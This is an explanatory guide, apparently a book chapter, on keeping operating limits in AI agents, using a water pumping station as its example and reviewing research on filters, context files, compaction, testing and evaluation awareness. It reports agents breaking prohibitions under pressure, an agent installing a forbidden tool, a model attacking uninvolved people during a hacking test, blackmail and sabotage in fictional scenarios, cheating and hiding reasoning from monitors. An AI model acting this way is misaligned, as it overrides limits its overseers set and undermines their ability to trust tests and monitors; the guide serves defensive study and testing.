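Changes to equipment can also leave a limit too loose. In 2003 the Texas City refinery lowered the tower's maximum operating pressure to 40 pounds per square inch, but the document listing its safe limits still gave 70 at the time of the accident. The same document had no upper limit for the liquid level. BP had a computer program meant to alert managers when a unit ran outside its limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting, and the program could not have flagged a high liquid level anyway because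 it had no limit to compare it with.

A regular review doesn't prevent this if the reviewer only has to sign. Managers at Texas City certified the start-up procedures every year as up to date and complete. A useful review requires the reviewer to check the cause of each limit, which is possible only if somebody has recorded it. For the tank at the pumping station, the record might look like this:

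| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit | Stop filling when the screen shows 4.3 metres |
| Reason | The sensor reads 0.2 metres low, so the true level is then 4.5 |
| Evidence | Ruth's dipstick measurements on 3 and 10 February |
| Owner | The station's maintenance engineer |
| Ends when | A technician recalibrates the sensor and a dipstick measurement confirms the reading |
| Review by | 1 September |

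The "ends when" entry matters more than the date. If the maintenance system alerts the owner whenever somebody closes a work order on that sensor, the limit can end the same day instead of wasting 0.2 metres of storage until September. The date covers changes that no work order records, such as slow sensor drift. Without either, an agent that reads a stale context file could keep obeying the limit for years.

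Each limit should belong to a post rather than a person, so that it still has an owner after Ruth or the engineer leaves. Making limits easier to tighten than to relax is also safer. Anyone on shift should be able to add a temporary limit, but relaxing a limit should need agreement from both its owner and someone who doesn't gain from the saving. Vaughan found that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the organisation they oversaw for money and authority, and could not run their own tests to challenge its engineers.

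The agent should not retire limits itself, because removing one improves its score. It can collect evidence, for instance that the dipstick and sensor readings have matched since the recalibration, and ask the owner to decide.

For V7, the "reason" entry would have to be "unknown", which is better than a guess that later staff would take for fact. The entry still needs an owner and a review date. By that date, the owner must have searched the old drawings and asked the retired operators, and must have planned a trial if neither provides a reason.

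## Getting a limit into an agent and keeping it there

Once the station has confirmed a limit and recorded its owner and review date, somebody still has to put it where it will affect what the agent does. There are four main ways to do this:

- a filter, which is software that blocks forbidden actions before they happen;
- a price, which the agent's objective subtracts whenever the agent does something costly;
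- text, which the agent reads before or while it works; and
- training on examples, which changes the model itself.

A filter restricts the agent to actions where *h*(*a*) ≤ 0, and the agent chooses the one that maximises *J*(*a*). With a penalty, the agent maximises *J*(*a*) − *w* × *n*(*a*), where *n* might count pump starts and *w* is the penalty for each start. Stating the limit in text or training the agent on it leaves every action available and only makes the agent more likely to choose a permitted one.

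### Filters and prices

A filter is a good way to enforce the rule about V7. Ines can set the control system to reject any command from the agent to open the valve, and Ruth can still open it by hand. The filter takes little work to set up, and it works regardless of what the agent has read or forgotten.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case where an instruction alone failed. An agent was told to be resourceful in general, but specifically not to install a certain tool. It installed the tool anyway after reading routine forwarded content, and later explained that the benefits "surely" cancelled the earlier order. The paper concludes that software should enforce prohibitions, although this was a single incident.

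A filter covers only the routes its designer thought of. If the agent can also reach V7 through a maintenance tool, that tool needs a filter too. A filter for frost would need a thermometer on the exposed pipe. Several filters together can leave the agent with no permitted action, as happened at the cooling plants, so the station needs a fallback.

A price is a good way to limit pump starts, because the station can weigh the cost of wear against the savings from cheap electricity. The hard part is estimating that cost. If a start costs the station more than the $15 that Ines charges for it, the agent will make some starts that lose money. Charging for one kind of wear can also lead the agent to cause another. For example, hydropower software that charged for starts kept turbines running at low load, which also wears them.

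Rare disasters are much harder to price. Suppose a burst main costs $200,000, and leaving the water still on a frosty evening bursts it one time in 50. The right price for leaving it still is then $4,000 an evening, far more than the $60 of electricity the agent would save. But if Ines guesses one time in 5,000, the price is only $40, and the agent leaves the water still.

Telling a language model the penalty for breaking a rule can make it less likely to follow the rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend a supplier. A regulation required a certified one, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions didn't mention a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the regulation every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of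 the time. When the fine was large and likely, it obeyed every time again.

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar at daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often once they were fined for it. Five of the twelve models still obeyed every time despite the small fine, so the effect depends heavily on the model. For the station, it is safer to put the $15 into the program that plans the pumps and to leave prices out of any text that forbids something.

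### Meta's context files

Language-model agents usually get local knowledge as text. Many coding agents load a context file, often named AGENTS.md, when they start work. In April 2026 Meta described how it produced context files for a data-processing pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages.

Agents working on this code often made changes that compiled but were subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and confusing them produced wrong output without an error. Dozens of values had to stay in the code permanently despite being labeled "deprecated", which normally means that something will be removed. The format programs used to store and exchange data still depended on them.

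Meta set more than 50 specialised agents to work on the problem. Two mapped the code, and 11 read every file and answered five questions about each module:

1. What does it configure?
2. How do people commonly modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns cause a build to fail?
4. How does it depend on other modules?
5. What undocumented team knowledge do the code comments contain?

Two more agents turned the answers into 59 context files, which other agents criticised, corrected and tested. Each file has 25 to 35 lines and lists useful commands, the few files that matter most, non-obvious patterns and related files. The agents documented more than 50 non-obvious patterns, and the deepest came from the fifth question. Automated jobs recheck the files every few weeks, because Meta considers an outdated file worse than none.

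In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with these files made about 40% fewer tool calls (steps in which an agent reads a file or runs a command). This shows that they found what they needed faster, but it doesn't measure how often they broke a limit. Breaking a limit can even reduce the number of calls, as when an agent deletes a deprecated value without first checking what depends on it.

Meta describes this as knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads. But the agents read code and comments and did not interview anyone, so they could recover only what the files contained or implied. They could not have discovered that a team avoids a certain server at quarter-end unless somebody had left a trace of it in the files. At the pumping station, the same method would find the 15-litre figure in the filing cabinet but would miss the white handrail.

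### Whether context files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help coding agents complete tasks. It used 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written their own context files. Four agents tried the tasks without a context file and with one they had generated. On the less-known projects, they also tried the tasks with the developers' file.

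Meta cites this research as showing that generated files reduced success. In the revised version of the study, the reduction was 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and neither was statistically significant. The generated files had a clearer effect on cost, raising it by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised success by 2.4%, which was also not significant, but they did significantly better than the generated ones.

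Meta replies that models already know famous projects such as Django from their training, so a file about them is redundant, whereas its own code is private. This is a fair objection to the results from popular projects, but generated files did no better on less-known ones. Those were also public Python projects, so the results might differ for private code in several languages. Meta also points out that its files are short and load only when relevant. Its six tasks can't resolve the disagreement, because it reports the number of calls but no success rate.

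Which parts of the files the agents used matters more for operating limits. Project overviews did not help the agents find the right files sooner, but the agents generally followed instructions. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This is encouraging because a limit is also an instruction. However, an agent has little reason not to use a recommended tool, while a limit may forbid the quickest way to finish the task.

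### Whether prohibitions fade

An agent may obey a limit at the start of a session and break it later. Most limits are prohibitions, so they would be especially vulnerable if agents stopped following prohibitions sooner than positive instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers.

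In each trial, a model helped debug a web application. On the second turn it received a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. On turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 it had to write a long report, which a program checked against all eight rules. In some trials, the model also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

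The best-known result comes from Mistral Large 3 without the extra descriptions. It obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports on turn 5 and 33% on turn 16, but always included the incident number. Gamage gives results for each rule for four models. Without the extra descriptions, they obeyed the rules at these rates:

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Other four prohibitions, turn 25 | Three requirements, turn 25 |
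|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 53–100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 10% | 93–100% | 33–100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 77% | 63% | 97–100% | 87–100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the fading therefore occurred in one rule, and Gemma showed almost none. Qwen also often left out a required closing mark, so models don't always follow requirements either. Models tend to use bullet points in reports, and a rule that conflicts with a strong habit may fade whether or not it is a prohibition. All eight rules concerned formatting, and nobody has shown that a rule such as "never open V7" would fade at the same rate.

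Gamage's explanation is that a rule gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. In two other models, 62% to 100% of the tool descriptions' effect came from their content, and neutral text of similar length produced the rest. The experiment can't rule out that a model is instead copying its own earlier replies, since they all contain the incident number, while a reply that obeys a prohibition contains nothing to copy.

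Gamage proposes repeating the prohibitions during a session, or ending the session before compliance falls below 50%. By that standard, the rules need repeating within about 7 turns for Qwen and 10 for Mistral. These intervals are based on the measured decay, and the remedy itself has not been tested. A limit that an agent breaks half the time is already useless. If copying is part of the explanation, Ines could also turn the prohibition into a requirement by having the agent begin every plan with "V7 shut", though this is untested too.

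### Limits that disappear from the text

A limit can also disappear during compaction, when a session grows too long for the model and the agent replaces the history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can work out what it is building from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

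In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the compaction summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so loss of the text was only part of the problem.

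Their remedy stores limits separately from the summary. A small language model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the agent receives along with every summary. The lists kept over 90% of constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the summaries alone. On two-choice test questions, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

The pumping agent can avoid most of this. It needs only the current readings, the day's pump starts and the list of limits for each decision, so the station's software can start a new session every 15 minutes and reload the list. An agent that spends hours tracing a fault in a computer system needs its history, so it needs the separate list.

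An agent also has to stop applying seasonal cautions at the right time. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, in conversations where some rules were later withdrawn. The model followed 89% of the active rules on the first turn and 65% on the eighth, and it sometimes obeyed rules that no longer applied. Asking it to keep its own list of current rules made the results worse. Ordinary software should therefore add the frost rule to the text the agent reads when the rule applies and remove it afterward. The software should use the forecast as well as the pipe's temperature, because Ruth starts leaving room in the tank at 1 p.m., before the frost arrives.

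### Wording and pressure

Precise limits are easier to follow. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a conversational agent's behaviour with its instructions. The agent followed only rules that anybody could check from the output, such as a two-sentence cap on replies, and none of the rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. "Keep at least 15 litres a second moving" is therefore likely to work better than "take care in frost".

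An agent may break even a precise rule under time pressure. When Okamoto and colleagues added an urgent deadline to a scenario with a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, each of the twelve models chose a certified supplier at most 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user wanted fully restored compliance in only one model.

An emergency sometimes justifies an exception to a limit, as the fire did when Ruth allowed P2 a third start. The rule should include the exception, in this case "unless the tank is below 2.5 metres". Otherwise the agent has to judge from somebody's tone whether the rule still applies, and operators are often in a hurry.

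### Training on examples

Training suits limits that operators apply by judgement, such as a rule for frosty nights when someone has to decide which nights qualify. Ines could collect records of past winter afternoons, with the weather readings and what Ruth did, and train a model to predict Ruth's decision. At five frosty nights a year, Ruth's 18 years would provide about 90 examples. That might be enough for a small statistical model with a few inputs, but the model would copy Ruth's mistakes.

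Language models can need far more examples. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to replace long policy documents with training on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples. This failed when examples were scarce, and performance fell by up to 46% as the rules went from one level of nested conditions to three. Ruth's corrections about third starts already have three levels. Adding training on paraphrases, questions and simulated scenarios improved performance, by up to 41% when examples were scarce.

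Nested rules were also hard to follow as text. When given the policy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, completed 84% of the simplest tasks and none of the most complex. An ordinary program can evaluate Ruth's nested conditions exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

A trained limit is also harder to withdraw. When contractors bury the exposed pipe, Ines can delete a line of text or switch off a filter in a minute, but to remove a trained limit she has to retrain the model and check that the old behaviour has gone.

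### Giving the reason with the rule

A rule can't list every case it should cover. For example, "keep 15 litres a second moving in the main" doesn't cover a temporary pipe that contractors lay above ground. If an agent also knows that the rule exists because exposed pipes freeze, it could work out that the temporary pipe needs protection too.

Language models can use reasons in this way when they judge other people's behaviour. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan asked models and people whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. One rule banned dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and an unruly monkey does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected the judgements of models and people, even in stories written after the models'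 training data ended.

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether explaining the reasons for rules improves a model's behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about five rules of conduct. One set gave only the rules, another added reasons, and a third added more detailed rules of the same total length as the reasons. Both additions improved behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, but reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with the detailed rules.

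*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail or sabotage. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour, misconduct fell to about 3%.

These are good reasons to expect explanations to help, but the evidence is indirect. Both experiments trained the models on large amounts of text about ethical conduct, whereas the station would add a sentence to a context file. Neither experiment measured whether an agent breaks an operating limit less often when it is given the reason for the limit.

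An agent can also use the reason for a rule to justify breaking it. If the frost rule mentions the exposed pipe, the agent may find a work order for burying the pipe and let the water stand before the contractors have finished. The written rule should state who can lift the limit as well as why it exists. For V7, the reason should stay "unknown", because an agent told that the valve sticks might treat a repair as permission to open it.

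### Choosing a form for each limit

The choice depends mainly on whether breaking the limit is ever worthwhile and whether software can recognise a breach.

| Kind of limit | Main form | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Wear margin | A price in the program that plans the work | A filter that caps daily starts, in case the price is too low |
| Do-not-touch rule | A filter on every route to the component | Text giving the reason, if known, and whom to ask |
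| Seasonal caution | A filter that software switches on by date, forecast or sensor | Text explaining the danger, or a trained model where operators judge by eye |

Some seasonal cautions are too vague for a filter to apply exactly. Software can't easily tell which changes are risky at quarter-end, and experienced administrators may disagree. The text given to the agent can include examples, while a filter requires a colleague's approval for every change to the finance servers that week. This will delay some harmless changes, but it doesn't depend on the agent recognising the risky ones.

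## Testing whether an agent has absorbed a limit

Ines can test a filter like any other software, by sending the forbidden command along every route and confirming that the control system rejects it. A limit taught through text or training needs a different test, because it works only if the agent follows it. The agent may follow it one evening and break it the next, so Ines needs to find out how far the agent has absorbed it.

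### Degrees of absorption

The frost rule shows six degrees to which an agent can absorb a limit.

| Degree | What Ines would see |
|---|---|
| It can recite the limit | Asked about frost, it answers that 15 litres a second must keep moving |
| It keeps the limit when reminded | It pumps all evening if the rule appears just before the decision |
| It keeps the limit unprompted when breaking it would pay | It pumps through an expensive evening although nobody has just mentioned frost |
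| It applies the limit to an unfamiliar case | It protects a temporary pipe that contractors have laid above ground |
| It relaxes the limit when the reason is absent | It rests the pumps on mild evenings, and in frost too once the owner has lifted the rule |
| It asks when unsure | It calls Ruth on a dry, windy night of the kind operators disagree about |

An agent that passes a test of stating a limit may still fail a test of keeping it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in versions where, when they asked it directly,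 it answered that an attack would harm real people.

An agent that follows a limit when reminded may still break it later, because it can lose track of the limit during a long session, or a summary can omit it. If Ines states the frost rule in the same message that asks for a decision, she learns only whether the agent obeys a fresh instruction.

An agent that follows the rule unprompted may have learned only "pump whenever this thermometer reads below 1 °C". That works for the pipe under the footbridge but not for a temporary pipe without a thermometer.

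An agent that never rests the pumps between November and March would pass at all of the first four degrees. Only a mild evening would show that it is wasting electricity. An agent can relax a limit on such an evening, but the owner still decides whether to retire it.

Finally, an agent could be right on every clearly frosty and every clearly mild evening but guess on a dry, windy one instead of asking. An agent can also ask too often, so a question counts as a success only when experienced operators would find the case unclear too.

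An agent can reach a higher degree without reaching the lower ones. A controller trained on Ruth's decisions might follow the frost rule without being able to state it, like the people who ran the simulated sugar factory well but answered questions about it badly. So Ines should test each degree separately.

### A test for the pumping station

Ines can run the agent in a simple simulation in which pumping raises the tank level and the town's demand lowers it. The simulation doesn't need to include what is behind valve V7, because Ines can record a breach and stop the run as soon as the agent tries to open the valve. Each winter run should begin at noon, so that the agent has time to leave room in the tank.

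She writes the cases in pairs that differ only in whether the limit applies.

| Limit | Version where it applies | Version where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum flow in frost | The exposed pipe is at −2 °C | The exposed pipe is at 8 °C |
| No more than two starts a day | P2 has already started twice | P2 has started once |
| Exception to the start limit | P2 has started twice and the tank is at 2.6 metres | P2 has started twice and the tank is at 2.4 metres |
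| Never open V7 | The cheaper route goes through V7 | The cheaper route goes through V4, which operators open freely |

Prices, demand and the other readings stay the same within each pair. If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, the difference must come from the limit or from chance, and repeating the pair shows which. The rule on V7 applies all year, so Ines cannot write a version in which opening V7 is allowed. She uses a different valve instead, which shows whether the agent has learned to avoid only V7 or valves in general.

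**Raising the temptation.** Ines then repeats each pair with different prices, so that breaking the limit saves $5, $20, $60 or $200. The agent should never break the frost rule. If it breaks the rule only once the saving reaches $60, it is treating the danger as a cost of between $20 and $60. But if the station relies on a price of $15 for each pump start, the agent should refuse a third start that saves $5 and make one that saves $20. Some cases should also include an urgent message from a manager, because a deadline badly affected the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested.

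**Withholding some limits.** Suppose the station has ten confirmed limits. Ines teaches the agent eight of them and leaves traces of the other two where a careful newcomer would look, such as a tag in the equipment list or a line in last week's shift notes. This tests whether the agent looks around before it acts. The agent can't be expected to guess a limit that has left no trace, but it can still ask before doing something that nobody in the records has done.

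**Leaving out a season.** For an agent that learns from records, Ines trains one copy on the whole year and another on April to October only, then gives both the January cases. If only the second copy lets the water stand, the first learned the rule from the winter records. The station should then expect similar trouble in other conditions that its records barely cover, such as a drought. A language model already knows that water freezes, so Ines should test that kind of agent with a caution that isn't general knowledge, such as the one about the leaves that clog P3's intake every spring.

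A program can check a plan's flow, valves and number of starts, but some plans need a person's judgement, such as one that stays within every limit but leaves the tank low before a holiday weekend. Ruth and an operator from another shift read these plans separately. Neither wrote the cases, because a writer knows which detail she changed and will look for it. Ines mixes the agent's plans with plans that operators made for the same days, all in the same format, so the judges can't favour their colleagues over the agent. If the judges disagree about a case, there is no right answer to score against, so Ines moves it to the group of cases where the agent should ask.

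She also has to keep the cases out of the agent's context file and training data. Otherwise a later version may pass because it has seen the answers.

### Scoring breaches and over-caution together

Counting only breaches rewards an agent that does nothing risky, and counting only savings rewards one that ignores the limits. Ines can instead count how often the agent gets both versions of a pair right. Four invented agents show how this works for the frost rule.

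| Agent | Breaches on frosty evenings | Needless pumping on mild evenings | Pairs with both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rests the pumps | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always pumps | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Usually tells the evenings apart | 5% | 10% | About 86% |

The first two agents behave in opposite ways, but both score zero because neither responds to frost. The last agent's score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, assuming its two kinds of error are independent.

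This score treats both errors as equally bad, which they are not. By the figures used earlier, letting the water stand on a frosty evening saves $60 of electricity and has a one-in-50 chance of causing $200,000 of damage. A breach therefore costs $3,940 on average, while needless pumping costs $60. Suppose that each year has five frosty evenings and 100 mild ones with expensive electricity:

- Agent A breaches on 4% of frosty evenings and pumps needlessly on 10% of mild ones. It costs 5 × 4% × $3,940 + 100 × 10% × $60 = $1,388 a year.
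- Agent B breaches on 1% of frosty evenings and pumps needlessly on 60% of mild ones. It costs 5 × 1% × $3,940 + 100 × 60% × $60 = $3,797 a year.

Agent A is the better choice although it breaches the limit four times as often. That would change if a burst main left a hospital without water, so Ines should report both error rates and let the station's managers decide how to weigh them. She should also count unnecessary questions as over-caution, weighted by how much of the operator's time they take.

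### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent never breaks the frost rule in 60 trials. If its true breach rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

An agent that breaches the limit in 5% of trials (*p* = 5%) has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of passing all 60, which is about one in 22. A breach rate of 4.9% would produce a clean result 5% of the time, and higher rates would do so less often. After 60 clean trials, Ines can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound.

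| Trials without a breach | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single breach in 60 trials raises the upper bound on the breach rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%. If Ines splits 60 trials evenly among three limits, each gets only 20, and each breach rate could still be as high as 14% even if she sees no breaches.

The trials also have to be independent. If Ines runs 12 different evenings five times each, and the agent does the same thing on every repeat, she really has 12 trials, which leave rates of up to 22% plausible. Repeating an evening only shows how consistent the agent is on that evening, so to learn about others she has to vary the weather, the demand, the prices and the wording of messages.

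Whether a 5% breach rate is good enough depends on how often the situation arises and how much harm a breach does. With five frosty evenings a year, an agent that breaches the limit on 5% of them has about a 23% chance of at least one breach each year. One in 50 breaches bursts the main, so the chance of a burst over ten years is about 5%. The station's operators might accept that risk or add a filter.

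No realistic number of trials can prove that an agent will never open valve V7. Even after 3,000 trials in which the agent never opened it, a rate of 0.1% would remain plausible. The agent makes 96 decisions a day, or about 35,000 a year, so if every decision gave it a reason to open V7, that rate would mean opening it about 35 times a year. Behavioural tests can still identify an agent that is likely to open the valve, but their limits are a strong reason to enforce do-not-touch rules with a filter and to use the tests for limits that a filter cannot express.

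### The Implicit Intelligence benchmark

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) is a public benchmark that tests something close to the limits that Ines withheld. In each of its 205 scenarios, a user makes a simple request of a phone assistant and leaves an important requirement unsaid. For example, a user who asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup.

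Each scenario is a text file describing a small world, with three to five apps, settings or other objects that the agent can inspect and change. The file also contains at least three rules about how this world behaves, which the agent doesn't see. A run has these steps:

1. The agent reads the request and the descriptions of the objects.
2. It chooses an action, such as checking whether a file has a backup.
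3. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, works out the result from the file and reports it.
4. The agent continues until it declares the task complete or has taken 50 steps.
5. A third model, GPT-5.2, checks the agent's actions and the final state against a list of usually three to five yes-or-no criteria.

The agent passes only if it meets every criterion. The criteria cover what it must do as well as what it must avoid, so an agent that refused to act would fail. The scenarios cover unstated goals (70), irreversible harm (56), privacy and security (46), and users' accessibility needs (33).

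Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

| Model | All scenarios passed | Irreversible-harm scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, the best model with public weights | 27.3% | 32.1% | 58.4% |
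| Gemma 3n E4B, the lowest scorer | 4.9% | 5.4% | 37.8% |

The margin of error for the leading models is nearly seven percentage points either way, so the ranking of the top two is uncertain. Giving models more time to reason hardly helped. Across six models, the change in pass rate ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.5.

The causes of failure are more useful for plant work than the ranking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 runs in which a model met only some of the criteria, although it could have found the information it lacked. The models often acted without first checking the state of the system, switched on a feature but missed a setting it depended on, or made a lasting change to meet a temporary need. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to archive old documents, some of which carried a label showing that a legal review was pending, in effect a do-not-touch rule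 recorded in the system. Seven models could have read the label but skipped the check 68% of the time. Successful runs typically began with a few checks of the system, such as where the sound was playing or what was in the calendar.

The 48.3% comes from scenarios selected for difficulty, so it doesn't estimate how often agents miss unstated requirements in ordinary use. A model drafted each scenario and made it harder until another model failed or it reached a maximum number of attempts. After human review, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model met 70% of the criteria or fewer and at least one met them all. The second condition is a sensible check that the scenario can be solved, but the first removes every scenario that all the models found easy. If every model had passed the same 800 of 1,000 candidate scenarios, a model that passed 48% of the other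 200 would have passed about 90% overall.

The selection may also distort comparisons between models. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to help decide which scenarios were hard enough, so the set contains cases chosen because one of these models failed. They don't list the top-ranked model, GPT-5.2-pro, among those used for selection.

The setting also differs from plant work. All 303 available actions come from Apple's Shortcuts app for phones. Some scenarios depend more on knowledge of the phone's features than on judgement, as Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede about one on caption languages. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, though asking is the best response for many operating limits, so the benchmark doesn't measure the last degree of absorption.

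All 16 models are now old. Their successors would probably do better, but a newer model isn't always better at this kind of task. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. A station that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore rerun its own tests, even if the new model is better at everything else.

The format would suit computer operations. A scenario might ask an agent to move a billing table to a new server tonight. The hidden requirement would be to wait because the finance team closes the quarter tomorrow, which the agent could learn from the team's calendar. The paired version, with the close three weeks away, would show whether the agent had read the calendar or just avoided billing systems.

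### Testing the model inside a controller

Engineers can also check a learned controller by examining its predictions before it controls anything. Luo and colleagues used such checks to catch the cooling-plant model whose predictions did not depend on the agent's actions. They called the checks unit tests, after the small tests programmers write for individual pieces of software.

In one test, the engineers took a recorded moment when the chillers were set to 42 °F, moved the setting half a degree up and down, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected.

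Experts could say which way energy use should move, and the engineers used records from similar weather to estimate by how much.

The engineers combined all the tests into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of that change,

where a lower score is better. The engineers sometimes accepted worse ordinary accuracy in return for a better score, because a controller has to know what its actions do.

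Engineers could test the pumping station's controller by taking the record of an evening at −4 °C and changing the flow from 15 litres a second to zero. The predicted pipe temperature should fall. If it doesn't, the controller has not learned that still water is dangerous, however accurate its predictions are for the recorded evenings.

An average can hide a poor score on the one relationship that matters, though. Suppose one model scores 0.2 on nine relationships and 1.8 on the link between flow and freezing, for an average of 0.36. Another scores 0.4 on all ten. The first model's lower average makes it look better, but it would be the worse choice in January. Ines should require a pass on every relationship behind an operating limit.

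The unit tests also need a known answer, so they can't cover opening V7, because nobody knows what that would do. A controller whose model passes may still break limits, because it can correctly predict that a pipe will freeze but have an objective that doesn't penalize freezing. The unit tests take little effort and catch a specific fault early, but the station also needs the behavioural tests.

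### Agents that suspect a test

An agent built on a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A controller that only processes sensor readings does not recognize tests, although unrealistic data can affect its behavior.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports what the institute found when it tested new models before their release. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of its runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

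Reading an agent's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. According to the same report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing it down could also suspect a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

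A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, signs inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to something it chose to do. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

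At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in tests and in real use on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of what people usually fear. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results a long way, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

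In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The result may still fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test measured.

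Together, these findings suggest that Ines should worry most about how the agent interprets the test. If it takes a frosty evening as a test of energy savings, it may let the water stand. If it takes it as a test of frost safety, it may pump more carefully than it would in real use. She can measure this by running the same pairs three times: unchanged, with a note that the exercise assesses energy savings, and with a note that it assesses pipe protection. If the breach rate changes with the note, the agent is partly responding to the test's supposed purpose, and its results won't predict its behaviour in January.

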